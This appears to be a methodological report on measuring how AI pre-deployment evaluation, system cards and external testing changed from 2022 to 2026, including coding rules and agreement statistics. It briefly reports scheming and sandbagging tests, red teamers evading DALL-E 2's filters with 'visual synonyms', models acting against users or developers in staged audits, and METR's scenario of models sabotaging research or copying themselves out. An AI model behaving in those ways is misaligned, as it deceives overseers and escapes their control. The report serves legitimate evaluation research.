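# Measuring how AI pre-deployment evaluation has changed since 2022

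## What pre-deployment evaluation is and how it looked in 2022

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers run these tests themselves and may also bring in outside experts, research organisations or government institutes. They often describe the work in a system card, which covers a release's testing, risks and safeguards and which some companies call a model card or safety report. In this report, a release is one named model, with a date, that people outside the developer can use. Earlier use by the developer's own staff does not count.

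Pre-deployment evaluation focuses mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best ones already available, though the boundary is unclear. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests models), describes choosing systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. The institute uses the amount of computation spent on training as a rough guide, and acknowledges that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

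### From a trained model to a released one

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which gives it wide abilities but unreliable behaviour. They then adjust it in a second stage, called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. This last step took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Because post-training takes so little computation, a developer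 can repeat it many times, so a model on its way to release may exist in many saved versions, or checkpoints.

The developer adds further safeguards around the finished model: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and limits on who gets access. Testing can happen at any stage of this process. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off from the developer's side. Testers can see early capabilities in a checkpoint without safeguards, but customers will never use that version, and later updates may make the findings obsolete. A checkpoint with most safeguards is closer to the product. Only the released system exactly matches what users get, but testing it is no longer pre-deployment evaluation.

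Developers sometimes build a helpful-only version of a model, which answers any request, including harmful ones, to find out the worst the model could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such a version of GPT-5 to subject-matter experts. The experts tried biological scenarios they had devised themselves and scored how much the answers would help an expert like them and how much they would help a novice.

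### Three kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. UK AISI uses "capture the flag" tasks extensively. The evaluators give the model a set of software tools and point it at a target computer system in which they have hidden a "flag". The model solves the task by finding the flag, so a program can score the attempt without human judgement. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because a better prompt or better tools might have changed the result. UK AISI says it is a long way from claiming that its methods show the most a model can do.

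An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to deceive, sabotage, or pursue goals that nobody gave it. Before the release of GPT-5, outside organisations tested it for scheming, the covert pursuit of such goals. OpenAI gave several organisations access to the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem. They could then look for sandbagging, which someone reading only the final answers could easily miss. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test.

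In safeguard testing, people attack a system's protections. Much of this is red teaming, which OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* defines as a structured process of probing for harmful capabilities, outputs or infrastructural threats. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing DALL-E, OpenAI's family of image generators, got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

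The behavior that one kind of test measures can affect the results of another. A model that refuses a dangerous question may score badly on a capability test even if it could answer correctly, which is why evaluators test helpful-only versions.

### Three releases of 2022

The starting point here is three OpenAI releases from 2022: InstructGPT in January, DALL-E 2 in April and ChatGPT in November. One company provides limited evidence about an industry, but the three releases differ a good deal in what OpenAI published about them.

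In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), OpenAI announced that InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, had become the default language model on its programming interface (API). Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that tests for falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On RealToxicityPrompts, which measures offensive output, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without that request, and when asked for toxic output, InstructGPT produced far more than GPT-3. It showed no reduction in social bias on two other datasets, Winogender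 and CrowS-Pairs.

None of these tests covered severe harm. The researchers first asked their contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They asked narrower questions instead, about sexual or violent content and the denigration of protected groups. They also acknowledged that the model would, in most cases, follow an instruction even if that could lead to real harm, because they had not trained it to refuse. To protect against harm, OpenAI relied on reviewing customers' applications, filtering content and monitoring for misuse.

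Calling this testing pre-deployment is also a stretch. InstructGPT models had been in beta on the API for more than a year, and the prompts for the main human evaluation came from customers already using OpenAI's models there. OpenAI explained in a footnote to the announcement that the models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method, so the published numbers are for closely related models rather than the deployed ones.

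DALL-E 2's release looks more like later practice. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), which gives the fullest account of the testers, reports that OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to red-team the system in February. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the broadcaster KQED that the company had consulted universities and civil society organisations before deployment about disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery around children. One of the red team's main suggestions was to open the system only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. About 400 people had access when Vox wrote. In May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), the company began adding up to 1,000 users a week, and a beta followed in July. Of the three releases, only this one has a published account that connects outsiders' advice to a decision about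 the release.

OpenAI published "Risks and Limitations" with the DALL-E 2 preview. The document described some of the system's worst faults, including gender and racial bias in pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* cited another example, in which the word "CEO" produced only white-passing men in business suits. OpenAI also warned of disinformation and harassment, and reported that filtering sexual content out of the training data had an unintended effect, as DALL-E 2 then generated fewer images of women in general. It acknowledged that the preview might lead others to invest more in the technology. Vox called the document a model card, and two years later Ahmad and colleagues counted it among OpenAI's system cards.

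ChatGPT came with much less documentation. OpenAI (2022) published a launch post that explained the training method and listed five limitations. Four concerned quality: plausible but wrong answers, sensitivity to phrasing, wordiness, and guessing at what the user meant instead of asking. The fifth was that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions or show bias. OpenAI used an automatic filter, its Moderation API, which it expected to miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. It also invited users to report harmful outputs and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits in a feedback contest. The post credited reinforcement learning from human feedback with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figure. It contained no test results, no names of testers, and no level of risk at which OpenAI would have held the model back. Ahmad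 and colleagues' 2024 list of the company's system cards includes none for ChatGPT.

InstructGPT's results can't substitute for ChatGPT's missing evaluation results. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT, but ChatGPT was built on a newer base model, in the GPT-3.5 series, and trained on partly new data.

### What did not exist yet

No developer in 2022 had published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a company must add protections or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first company policies of this kind to September 2023. Without thresholds, companies had no agreed response to a worrying test result. OpenAI's managers restricted DALL-E 2 on the advice of its red team, but they could have rejected that advice.

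Government testers were missing too. UK AISI dates its own work from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT.

There was also no standard form of report. Vox noted in 2022 that some developers had voluntarily taken up model cards, but the field had no repeatable standards for measuring and mitigating the risks those cards describe. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the industry had no agreed way to measure bias and that researchers had studied the question far too little. Evaluations also covered a narrower range of subjects than they did a year later. OpenAI's outside experts for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included specialists in biorisk, cybersecurity and nuclear risks, but the published accounts of the three 2022 releases mention no such specialists.

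### Why measure practice, and in what quantities

People now make two claims about pre-deployment evaluation: that it has improved a great deal since 2022, and that it has improved but is failing anyway. Both need a measure of what evaluators do that is independent of how the models later behaved. If "better evaluation" meant "fewer harmful models", the second claim would contradict itself, and the first would be true in any year when nothing went wrong, however little anyone had tested. Even a carefully tested model can do damage, and UK AISI considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

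Five quantities cover most of what changed:

1. What developers publish about each release.
2. What they test, in particular dangerous capabilities and alignment.
3. Who outside the company tests the model.
4. What government institutes test.
5. How long testers get before release.

The five measures are kept separate because they can change independently. A company can publish a longer document while giving outsiders less time to test, and a single score would hide that. Time is measured separately because the most thorough testing is slow. UK AISI, for example, allows several weeks for its most intensive tests. None of the five measures the quality of the tests, so a developer could do well on all of them with mediocre tests.

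The results for the 2022 releases are as follows. "Not stated" means that the public record doesn't show whether the answer is yes or no.

| | InstructGPT (January) | DALL-E 2 (April) | ChatGPT (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Paper and announcement with test results | Risk document | Launch post without test results |
| Tested | Truthfulness, toxicity, bias, instruction-following | Bias, disinformation, explicit and violent images | Not stated |
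| Outside testers | About 40 paid contractors rated answers; independent evaluators not stated | 23 researchers | Not stated |
| Government institutes | No; none existed | No; none existed | No; none existed |
| Time for testers | Not stated | Began in February; length not stated | Not stated |

The government row is a firm "no" because the institute did not exist at the time. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited the researchers in February and opened the preview in April, so the researchers had between one and three months before the first outside users arrived, if they started promptly. The number of hours they worked is unknown.

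### Practice and disclosure

Practice is what developers and testers did, and disclosure is what they told the public about it. Outsiders can directly observe only the disclosure. For ChatGPT, the two may be far apart. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI has conducted external red teaming for frontier deployments since DALL-E 2, which would include ChatGPT if the company regarded it as a frontier deployment. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, independent evaluations of early checkpoints started with GPT-4, which came out after ChatGPT. The two statements are compatible, since red teaming and independent evaluation are different activities, but neither mentions ChatGPT, so its entry has to stay at "not stated".

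Reports by outside testers do not solve the problem. OpenAI says that its third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. To its credit, the company published these terms, but they mean that the lack of a tester's report on a model is poor evidence that no test took place.

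If red teamers tested ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 and OpenAI never disclosed it, the 2022 baseline is too low, and part of the apparent growth in testing since then is only growth in disclosure.

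## Choosing the releases to count and recording them consistently

Most results about evaluation practice are shares, such as the share of releases that had an outside tester, so they depend on which releases are counted. In July 2026 OpenAI launched three models together, with one system card covering all three. Counting every named model adds three documented releases to that year, while counting only flagships adds one. Choices like this can shift a trend line as much as a real change in testing, so researchers should write down their counting rules before looking at what the developers published.

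### Which releases to include

One option is to include every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. A natural cut-off is 10²⁵ operations, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But this would remove InstructGPT from the 2022 baseline, because training its base model, GPT-3, took only about 3 × 10²³ operations. It would also exclude some efficiently trained models, such as V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of the best-known open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). DeepSeek reported training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Minor updates to a large model would all be included, because each inherits the computation of the model it updates. Many developers also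 don't publish their training computation, so someone has to estimate it.

With a capability index, the researcher can include any model that came close to the best of its day, rather than apply a fixed threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, partly used this approach to choose companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies on safety. It used the rankings of 11 April 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but also considered evidence of continued investment and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. DeepSeek then released V4 after the cut-off. A ranking from a single day can therefore exclude a developer just before its next important release, so it is safer to include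 any developer that reached the top ten at some point in the year. This rule works well for open-weight models, because anyone can run and score them, but it can miss a model that only selected partners can use, which may never appear on a public leaderboard.

The flagship rule counts each developer's most capable model. It works for every year since 2022 and keeps minor updates from dominating the sample, but someone has to decide which models are flagships. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it considers Gemini 3.0 Pro, not the later 3.1 Pro, its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. It published a full framework report for 3.0 Pro. Its documentation for 3.1 Pro was shorter and didn't mention some very minor fine-tuning between the tested version and the released one. A researcher who accepts Google's label would leave 3.1 Pro, the less documented release, out of the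 data.

The rule also leaves out some models that matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies the flagship, Sol, and the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Updates can also bring new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* relies on the safeguards described in the July card but includes the company's first dedicated evaluations of behaviour towards users under 18.

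On balance, flagships make the best main sample, provided the researcher decides which models count as flagships. A workable definition is the most capable model the developer has so far made available to any outside users, which brings Gemini 3.1 Pro back in if it was more capable than 3.0 Pro. Other named models go into the same file with a flag and a family identifier, so that anyone can rerun the analysis with them included. For open-weight models, only the original developer's version counts, not modified copies that other people publish.

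The sample must not be limited to releases that have a system card. The institute's survey shows how much that limit could distort the result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they had commissioned external testing before release, so a sample of those four gives 100%. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had not, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't reply. Across all nine companies, the survey gives four yeses, one no and four unknowns.

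### Which date counts as deployment

Whether a test was "pre-deployment" depends on the deployment date, and in 2026 the largest developers often released models in stages. The main date should be the first day outsiders could use the model for their own purposes. Access for evaluators doesn't count. The date of general access goes in a separate column.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why both dates are needed. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company opened a preview to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the request of the US government. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) dates public access to 9 July, with a rollout of up to 24 hours. OpenAI had outside experts attacking the model's safeguards and planned to continue this during the preview. Testing during those 13 days counts as pre-deployment only if 9 July is the release date. The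 earlier date fits the definition of a release, since the partners were already users, but a researcher who cares mainly about exposure to the general public could reasonably prefer the later one.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, so they need separate rows with a shared identifier. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A test of the underlying model's capabilities counts for both, but a test of Fable 5's safeguards counts only for Fable 5.

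Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. On 12 June it received a US export control directive suspending access for foreign nationals, and it disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates Fable 5's return to 1 July. Mythos 5 returned earlier for some US organisations, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026). The release date for both stays in June, and the suspension and return go in a log of events. Otherwise any testing during the shutdown would count as pre-deployment, even though the public had already used the model.

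In its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access from 3 September and promised access to ChatGPT subscribers and API customers "over the coming days". The coder can record 3 September as the date of limited access, but needs a dated release note or news report to record the day wider access began, since the promise doesn't show that it did.

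Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, has no general-access date because Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. That entry is "not applicable" rather than missing. The model's most interesting date is the start of internal use on 24 February 2026, when, according to Anthropic's system card, the company made an early version available to its own staff.

### Use inside the company

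METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that even the first day of outside access is too late a deadline for testing. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model might pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's hardware. Testing that starts after internal use begins can't prevent harm that has already happened. METR still thinks pre-deployment testing is probably necessary, but it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

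A dataset can accommodate this argument by also recording when internal use began, though that date is hard to determine. Internal use usually grows from one team to many, so the coder needs a definition of its start. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes development access, which lets specific teams test or build the model, from broad deployment, which lets many teams use it for normal work. The start of broad deployment is the better date to record, since some development access has to come before any test.

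The institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal deployment, and that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI's survey answers concern GPT-5.5. OpenAI may not have been the only company to disclose this, because the report's survey table also lists the answer "Before" for a second company. These are the companies' own accounts, and most of the nine companies gave none.

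Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before wider internal use, and the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* includes a section on that assessment. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes the assessment as a new 24-hour review focused on alignment, and notes Anthropic's acknowledgement that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says in the system card that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human interaction than with earlier models. A "yes" for testing before internal use is therefore correct, but it refers to one day of testing that missed the most concerning behaviours.

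### Saving documents as first published

Developers change system cards after publication. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026 to add information about API safeguards, according to an OpenAI note reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such edits. OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 listed the "five most important things" to know, and by the public launch the list had six. Anthropic's site has two copies of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at different addresses. Both include a list of changes, and in one of them Anthropic corrects its description of how it ran the BenchCAD benchmark.

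These edits aren't improper, and corrections are welcome, but a researcher who downloads a card months later may credit the developer with information that wasn't public on release day. To avoid this, the researcher can save the file on release day, along with its address, the time and a SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. The researcher then scores the saved version and stores later ones separately. A changed hash shows only that something is different, so a person still has to compare the texts. For example, one edit that ConductAtlas logged on the GPT-5.5 page only replaced some links to other posts.

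The best measurement of undisclosed editing concerns a different kind of document, the safety frameworks in which companies set capability thresholds. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) covers the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of the change from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

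Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of them (30%) and, for another 134, named the commitment or its general class but not what had changed. A reader therefore could not have fully identified 252 of the changes (64%) from the accounts. This was true of 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In one weakening that bears directly on outside testing, OpenAI's commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" became a discretionary clause in the next version, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned it.

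The 30% is more reliable than the 64%. The coders mostly agreed on whether an account pointed to a change at all, but they often disagreed about whether it had announced the change fully or only partially, and the 64% depends on that distinction. Both figures also depend on the unit of counting, falling to 20% and 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment. Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were all Claude models, made by one of the companies under study. Zhu deliberately excluded system cards because they report what a developer did at one point in time, so neither percentage estimates how often developers quietly edit system cards. The archiving problem still applies to them, though. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same address or version label, two of them with material changes.

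### The coding sheet

Each release gets one row. The first columns hold the model's name, developer and family, the type of access, the dates, and the hash of the saved document. The remaining columns are questions, and each takes one of four values:

- **Yes**: a public source confirms it.
- **No**: a public source denies it, or it was impossible at the time.
- **Not stated**: the coder searched the agreed sources and found neither.
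- **Not applicable**: the question doesn't arise, because of the answer to an earlier one or the type of release.

Here are five questions for a release from each end of the period:

| Question | ChatGPT (2022) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish a system card? | No | Yes |
| Did an external evaluator test the model before release? | Not stated | Yes |
| Did external testing finish before broad internal use? | Not stated | No |
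| Did a government institute test the model before release? | No | Yes |
| Does the system card report the institute's results? | Not applicable | Yes |

The coder backs every "yes" and "no" with a quotation and its location. An answer for one model must not be reused for another. OpenAI's admission about internal use, for example, applies to GPT-5.5 and can't fill the same cell for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a developer doesn't say whether it ran a test, the coder should record "not stated" rather than "no", even if the developer had every opportunity to mention the test. How to treat these gaps statistically is a later decision, and it requires the sheet to keep the two answers separate.

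### Checking one coder against another

Two people should code the same sample of releases from the same saved documents without seeing each other's answers. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who mostly write "yes" will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The numbers below are invented. Two coders have answered the question about external evaluators for 50 releases:

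| | B: yes | B: no | B: not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 20 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| **A: no** | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| **A: not stated** | 1 | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| **Total** | 22 | 8 | 20 | 50 |

The two coders agree on the 20 + 5 + 14 = 39 cases on the diagonal, so pₒ = 39/50 = 0.78. Multiplying their shares for each value and adding the results gives a chance agreement of 0.44 × 0.44 + 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.36 × 0.40 ≈ 0.37. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.65.

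Kappa has no natural pass mark. Zhu used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for which Krippendorff set 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The invented coders' kappa falls just short of that. Seven of their eleven disagreements in the table are between "no" and "not stated". Merging those two values as a check raises kappa to about 0.84, so the coders can recognise a "yes" but need a clearer rule for "no". They should rewrite the rule, code a fresh sample, and have a third person settle any remaining disagreements.

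Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every case has the same answer. In one of Zhu's checks, the coders agreed on 93% of rows about whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43 because almost all the rows were material, which made chance agreement very high. The same will happen with a question such as whether a leading developer published a system card in 2026, so the raw percentage agreement belongs next to kappa for every question.

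## Measuring what developers publish about each release

A researcher can record whether a system card exists, count the days between the release and the card's publication, or score the card against a fixed checklist. Each measure is more useful than the last but takes more work.

### Whether a card exists

The coder should classify a document by its contents, because its title can be an unreliable guide to what it is. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses the phrase "this model card" in its introduction.

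Some models are released without a full card of their own. OpenAI documented GPT-5.1 in an addendum to the GPT-5 card, with updated results from its baseline safety tests. According to the post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a card only for Thinking. The post argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro.

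A yes or no would hide these differences, so the column needs three values: own card, shared card or addendum, and none. A shared card should count for a model only if it names that model and gives at least one result for it. By this rule, GPT-5.1 gets "shared card or addendum" and GPT-5.4 Pro gets "none". The post says that, to its authors' best knowledge, OpenAI ran no safety evaluations on GPT-5.4 Pro. A missing card can't establish that no evaluations were run, so the entry for testing should stay at "not stated".

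Almost all of the most-downloaded open-weight models now have a model card, so checking whether one exists provides little information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, as of 11 January 2026. It found that 498 had a model card, but only 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields and 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

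The 75.2% figure overstates safety reporting because the researchers searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, and a card can contain such words without any test behind them. They found that safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had evaluated it. The most popular models were no better documented, as downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards had many of the keywords, while those for Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had few.

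The figure for use policies also depends on a coding rule. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so including the policy would raise the figure from about 21% to about 40%. Their rule is reasonable for a study of what downloaders see, but another researcher could reasonably count the policy.

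*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar gap in a different set of 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the technical categories on its checklist, but often fewer than half covered the safety-critical ones.

### How many days late

The lag is the number of days from the first outside access to the first publication of a card. Five releases from 2025 and 2026 show what the coder has to deal with:

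| Release | First outside access | First card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at launch | No end date |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | 9 to 42 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Same time as the model | 0 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No end date |

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and hadn't published a model card by 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that this broke public commitments on AI safety. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April and ran to six pages. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". Google published a longer report in late June.

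Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It considered the March version a preview and had planned to publish the detailed report after general availability. This report counts the first outside access as the release date, which makes the April card about three weeks late, though it was early relative to general availability. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that UK AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5, which may well be true but doesn't address the lawmakers' complaint about publication.

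Grok 4 has a range because it is unclear when its model card was first published. Microsoft, which offers the model on its cloud service, gives 9 July 2025 as the release date. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July that there was still no card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", so an earlier version may have existed. A copy saved on the day the card was first published would have established the date.

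According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, this was xAI's first model card. The company has published them regularly since then, including the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* in September 2025 and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* in November 2025. It still received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. The cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 describe models that were already available but give no release dates, so the coder needs another source to calculate the lag.

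OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, an AI red-teaming company, then tested the model and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. One company's test doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 was dangerous, but it is another reason for the researcher, not the developer, to decide which models count.

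GPT-5.3-Codex has a lag of zero, the best possible, but its release still caused a dispute that the lag can't settle. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to apply safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, and that it believed the model lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the card.

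Average lags are misleading because releases without a card have no lag to measure. Leaving them out lets a developer improve its average by skipping a card instead of publishing it late. A better measure is the share of releases with a card on the release day, after 30 days and after 180 days. For the five releases in the table, the shares are one in five on the day, two or three in five after 30 days and three in five after 180 days, assuming OpenAI hasn't since added a card for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4 Pro. Most of these releases are problem cases, so the shares only illustrate the method and can't be generalised to the industry.

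In a broader sample, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 evaluations of social impact that developers had run on their own models. The developers reported 1,302 of them (87%) at release and the other 191 later. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 through its API without a report, and fairness results became available a year and a half later. A late document can therefore score well on a checklist even though it came too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the model.

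### Why page count misleads

System cards are known for being long. Their length is easy to measure, but page counts depend on what fills the pages and where the coder starts counting. For example, OpenAI attached GPT-4's March 2023 system card to a longer technical report, so the same card can seem much longer in one file than in another.

xAI's two cards from 2026 are a good test because the company and the year are the same. The Grok 4.20 card, from April, has eight pages including references. They cover refusals, resistance to attacks, deception, dangerous capabilities and an automated alignment audit, in which xAI put the model in staged scenarios and measured how often it acted against its user (14%) or against xAI (4%). xAI also says in the card that outside evaluators tested an early version.

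xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, has 22 pages. In its introduction, the company describes the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, and about ten pages go to coding, office work, AI research and search. The sections on cyber, biology, refusals and behaviour run from page 14 to page 21, so they are about as long as the whole April card. The table of contents lists no alignment audit. Someone counting pages would conclude that xAI's reporting had nearly tripled in three months.

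Developers can also drop information from one system card to the next, which counting pages would not reveal. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and suggested that the card overstates how far readers can verify its contents. The contamination details matter because a model can score well on a test by having seen the answers in training.

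### When one release has several documents

Developers increasingly split the evidence on a single release across multiple documents. In the April 2025 model card, Google promised a detailed technical report for each model family and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences". It also published a separate framework report for Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI publishes addenda to its system cards.

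The best way to measure what a developer published about a release is to score a bundle of documents, made up of every file from the developer that names the release and gives results or a risk judgement for it. A coder who opens only the system card will mark evaluations as missing when the developer published them elsewhere, while one who searches everything the developer has ever published will credit the release with evidence that came months later. A risk report covering several models goes into the bundle of each model it names. The bundle excludes general safety frameworks because they contain promises and procedures but no results.

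The coder should also date the bundle, because its contents can change after release. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bundle was empty on release day, held a six-page model card after 30 days, and included the longer report after 180. Scoring the bundle at all three points distinguishes developers that publish little from those that publish slowly. The coder should record which file satisfied each item and, in a separate column, the number of files, because four documents are harder for a reader to find than one.

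### Scoring the contents with STREAM

The most developed checklist is for chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, but not red teaming or experiments on how much a model helps human participants.

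STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance**: the danger the test relates to, the results that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction and grading**: the number and type of questions, how the grading rules were made, and who or what did the grading.
- **Elicitation**: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to get the model's best performance.
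- **Model performance**: typical scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance**: how people did on the same test, or another comparison if a human one isn't feasible.
- **Interpretation**: the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, predictions about future performance, the time allowed for studying the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements.

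The applicable criteria depend on the test. Three apply to tests with human graders and three to tests with automated graders, and the baseline criteria differ depending on whether the test has a human baseline. A test with human graders and a human baseline has 23 applicable criteria. For each criterion, the assessor checks the report against a list of elements. The report partially satisfies the criterion if it includes the stated minimum, and fully satisfies it if it also includes all or most of the remaining elements.

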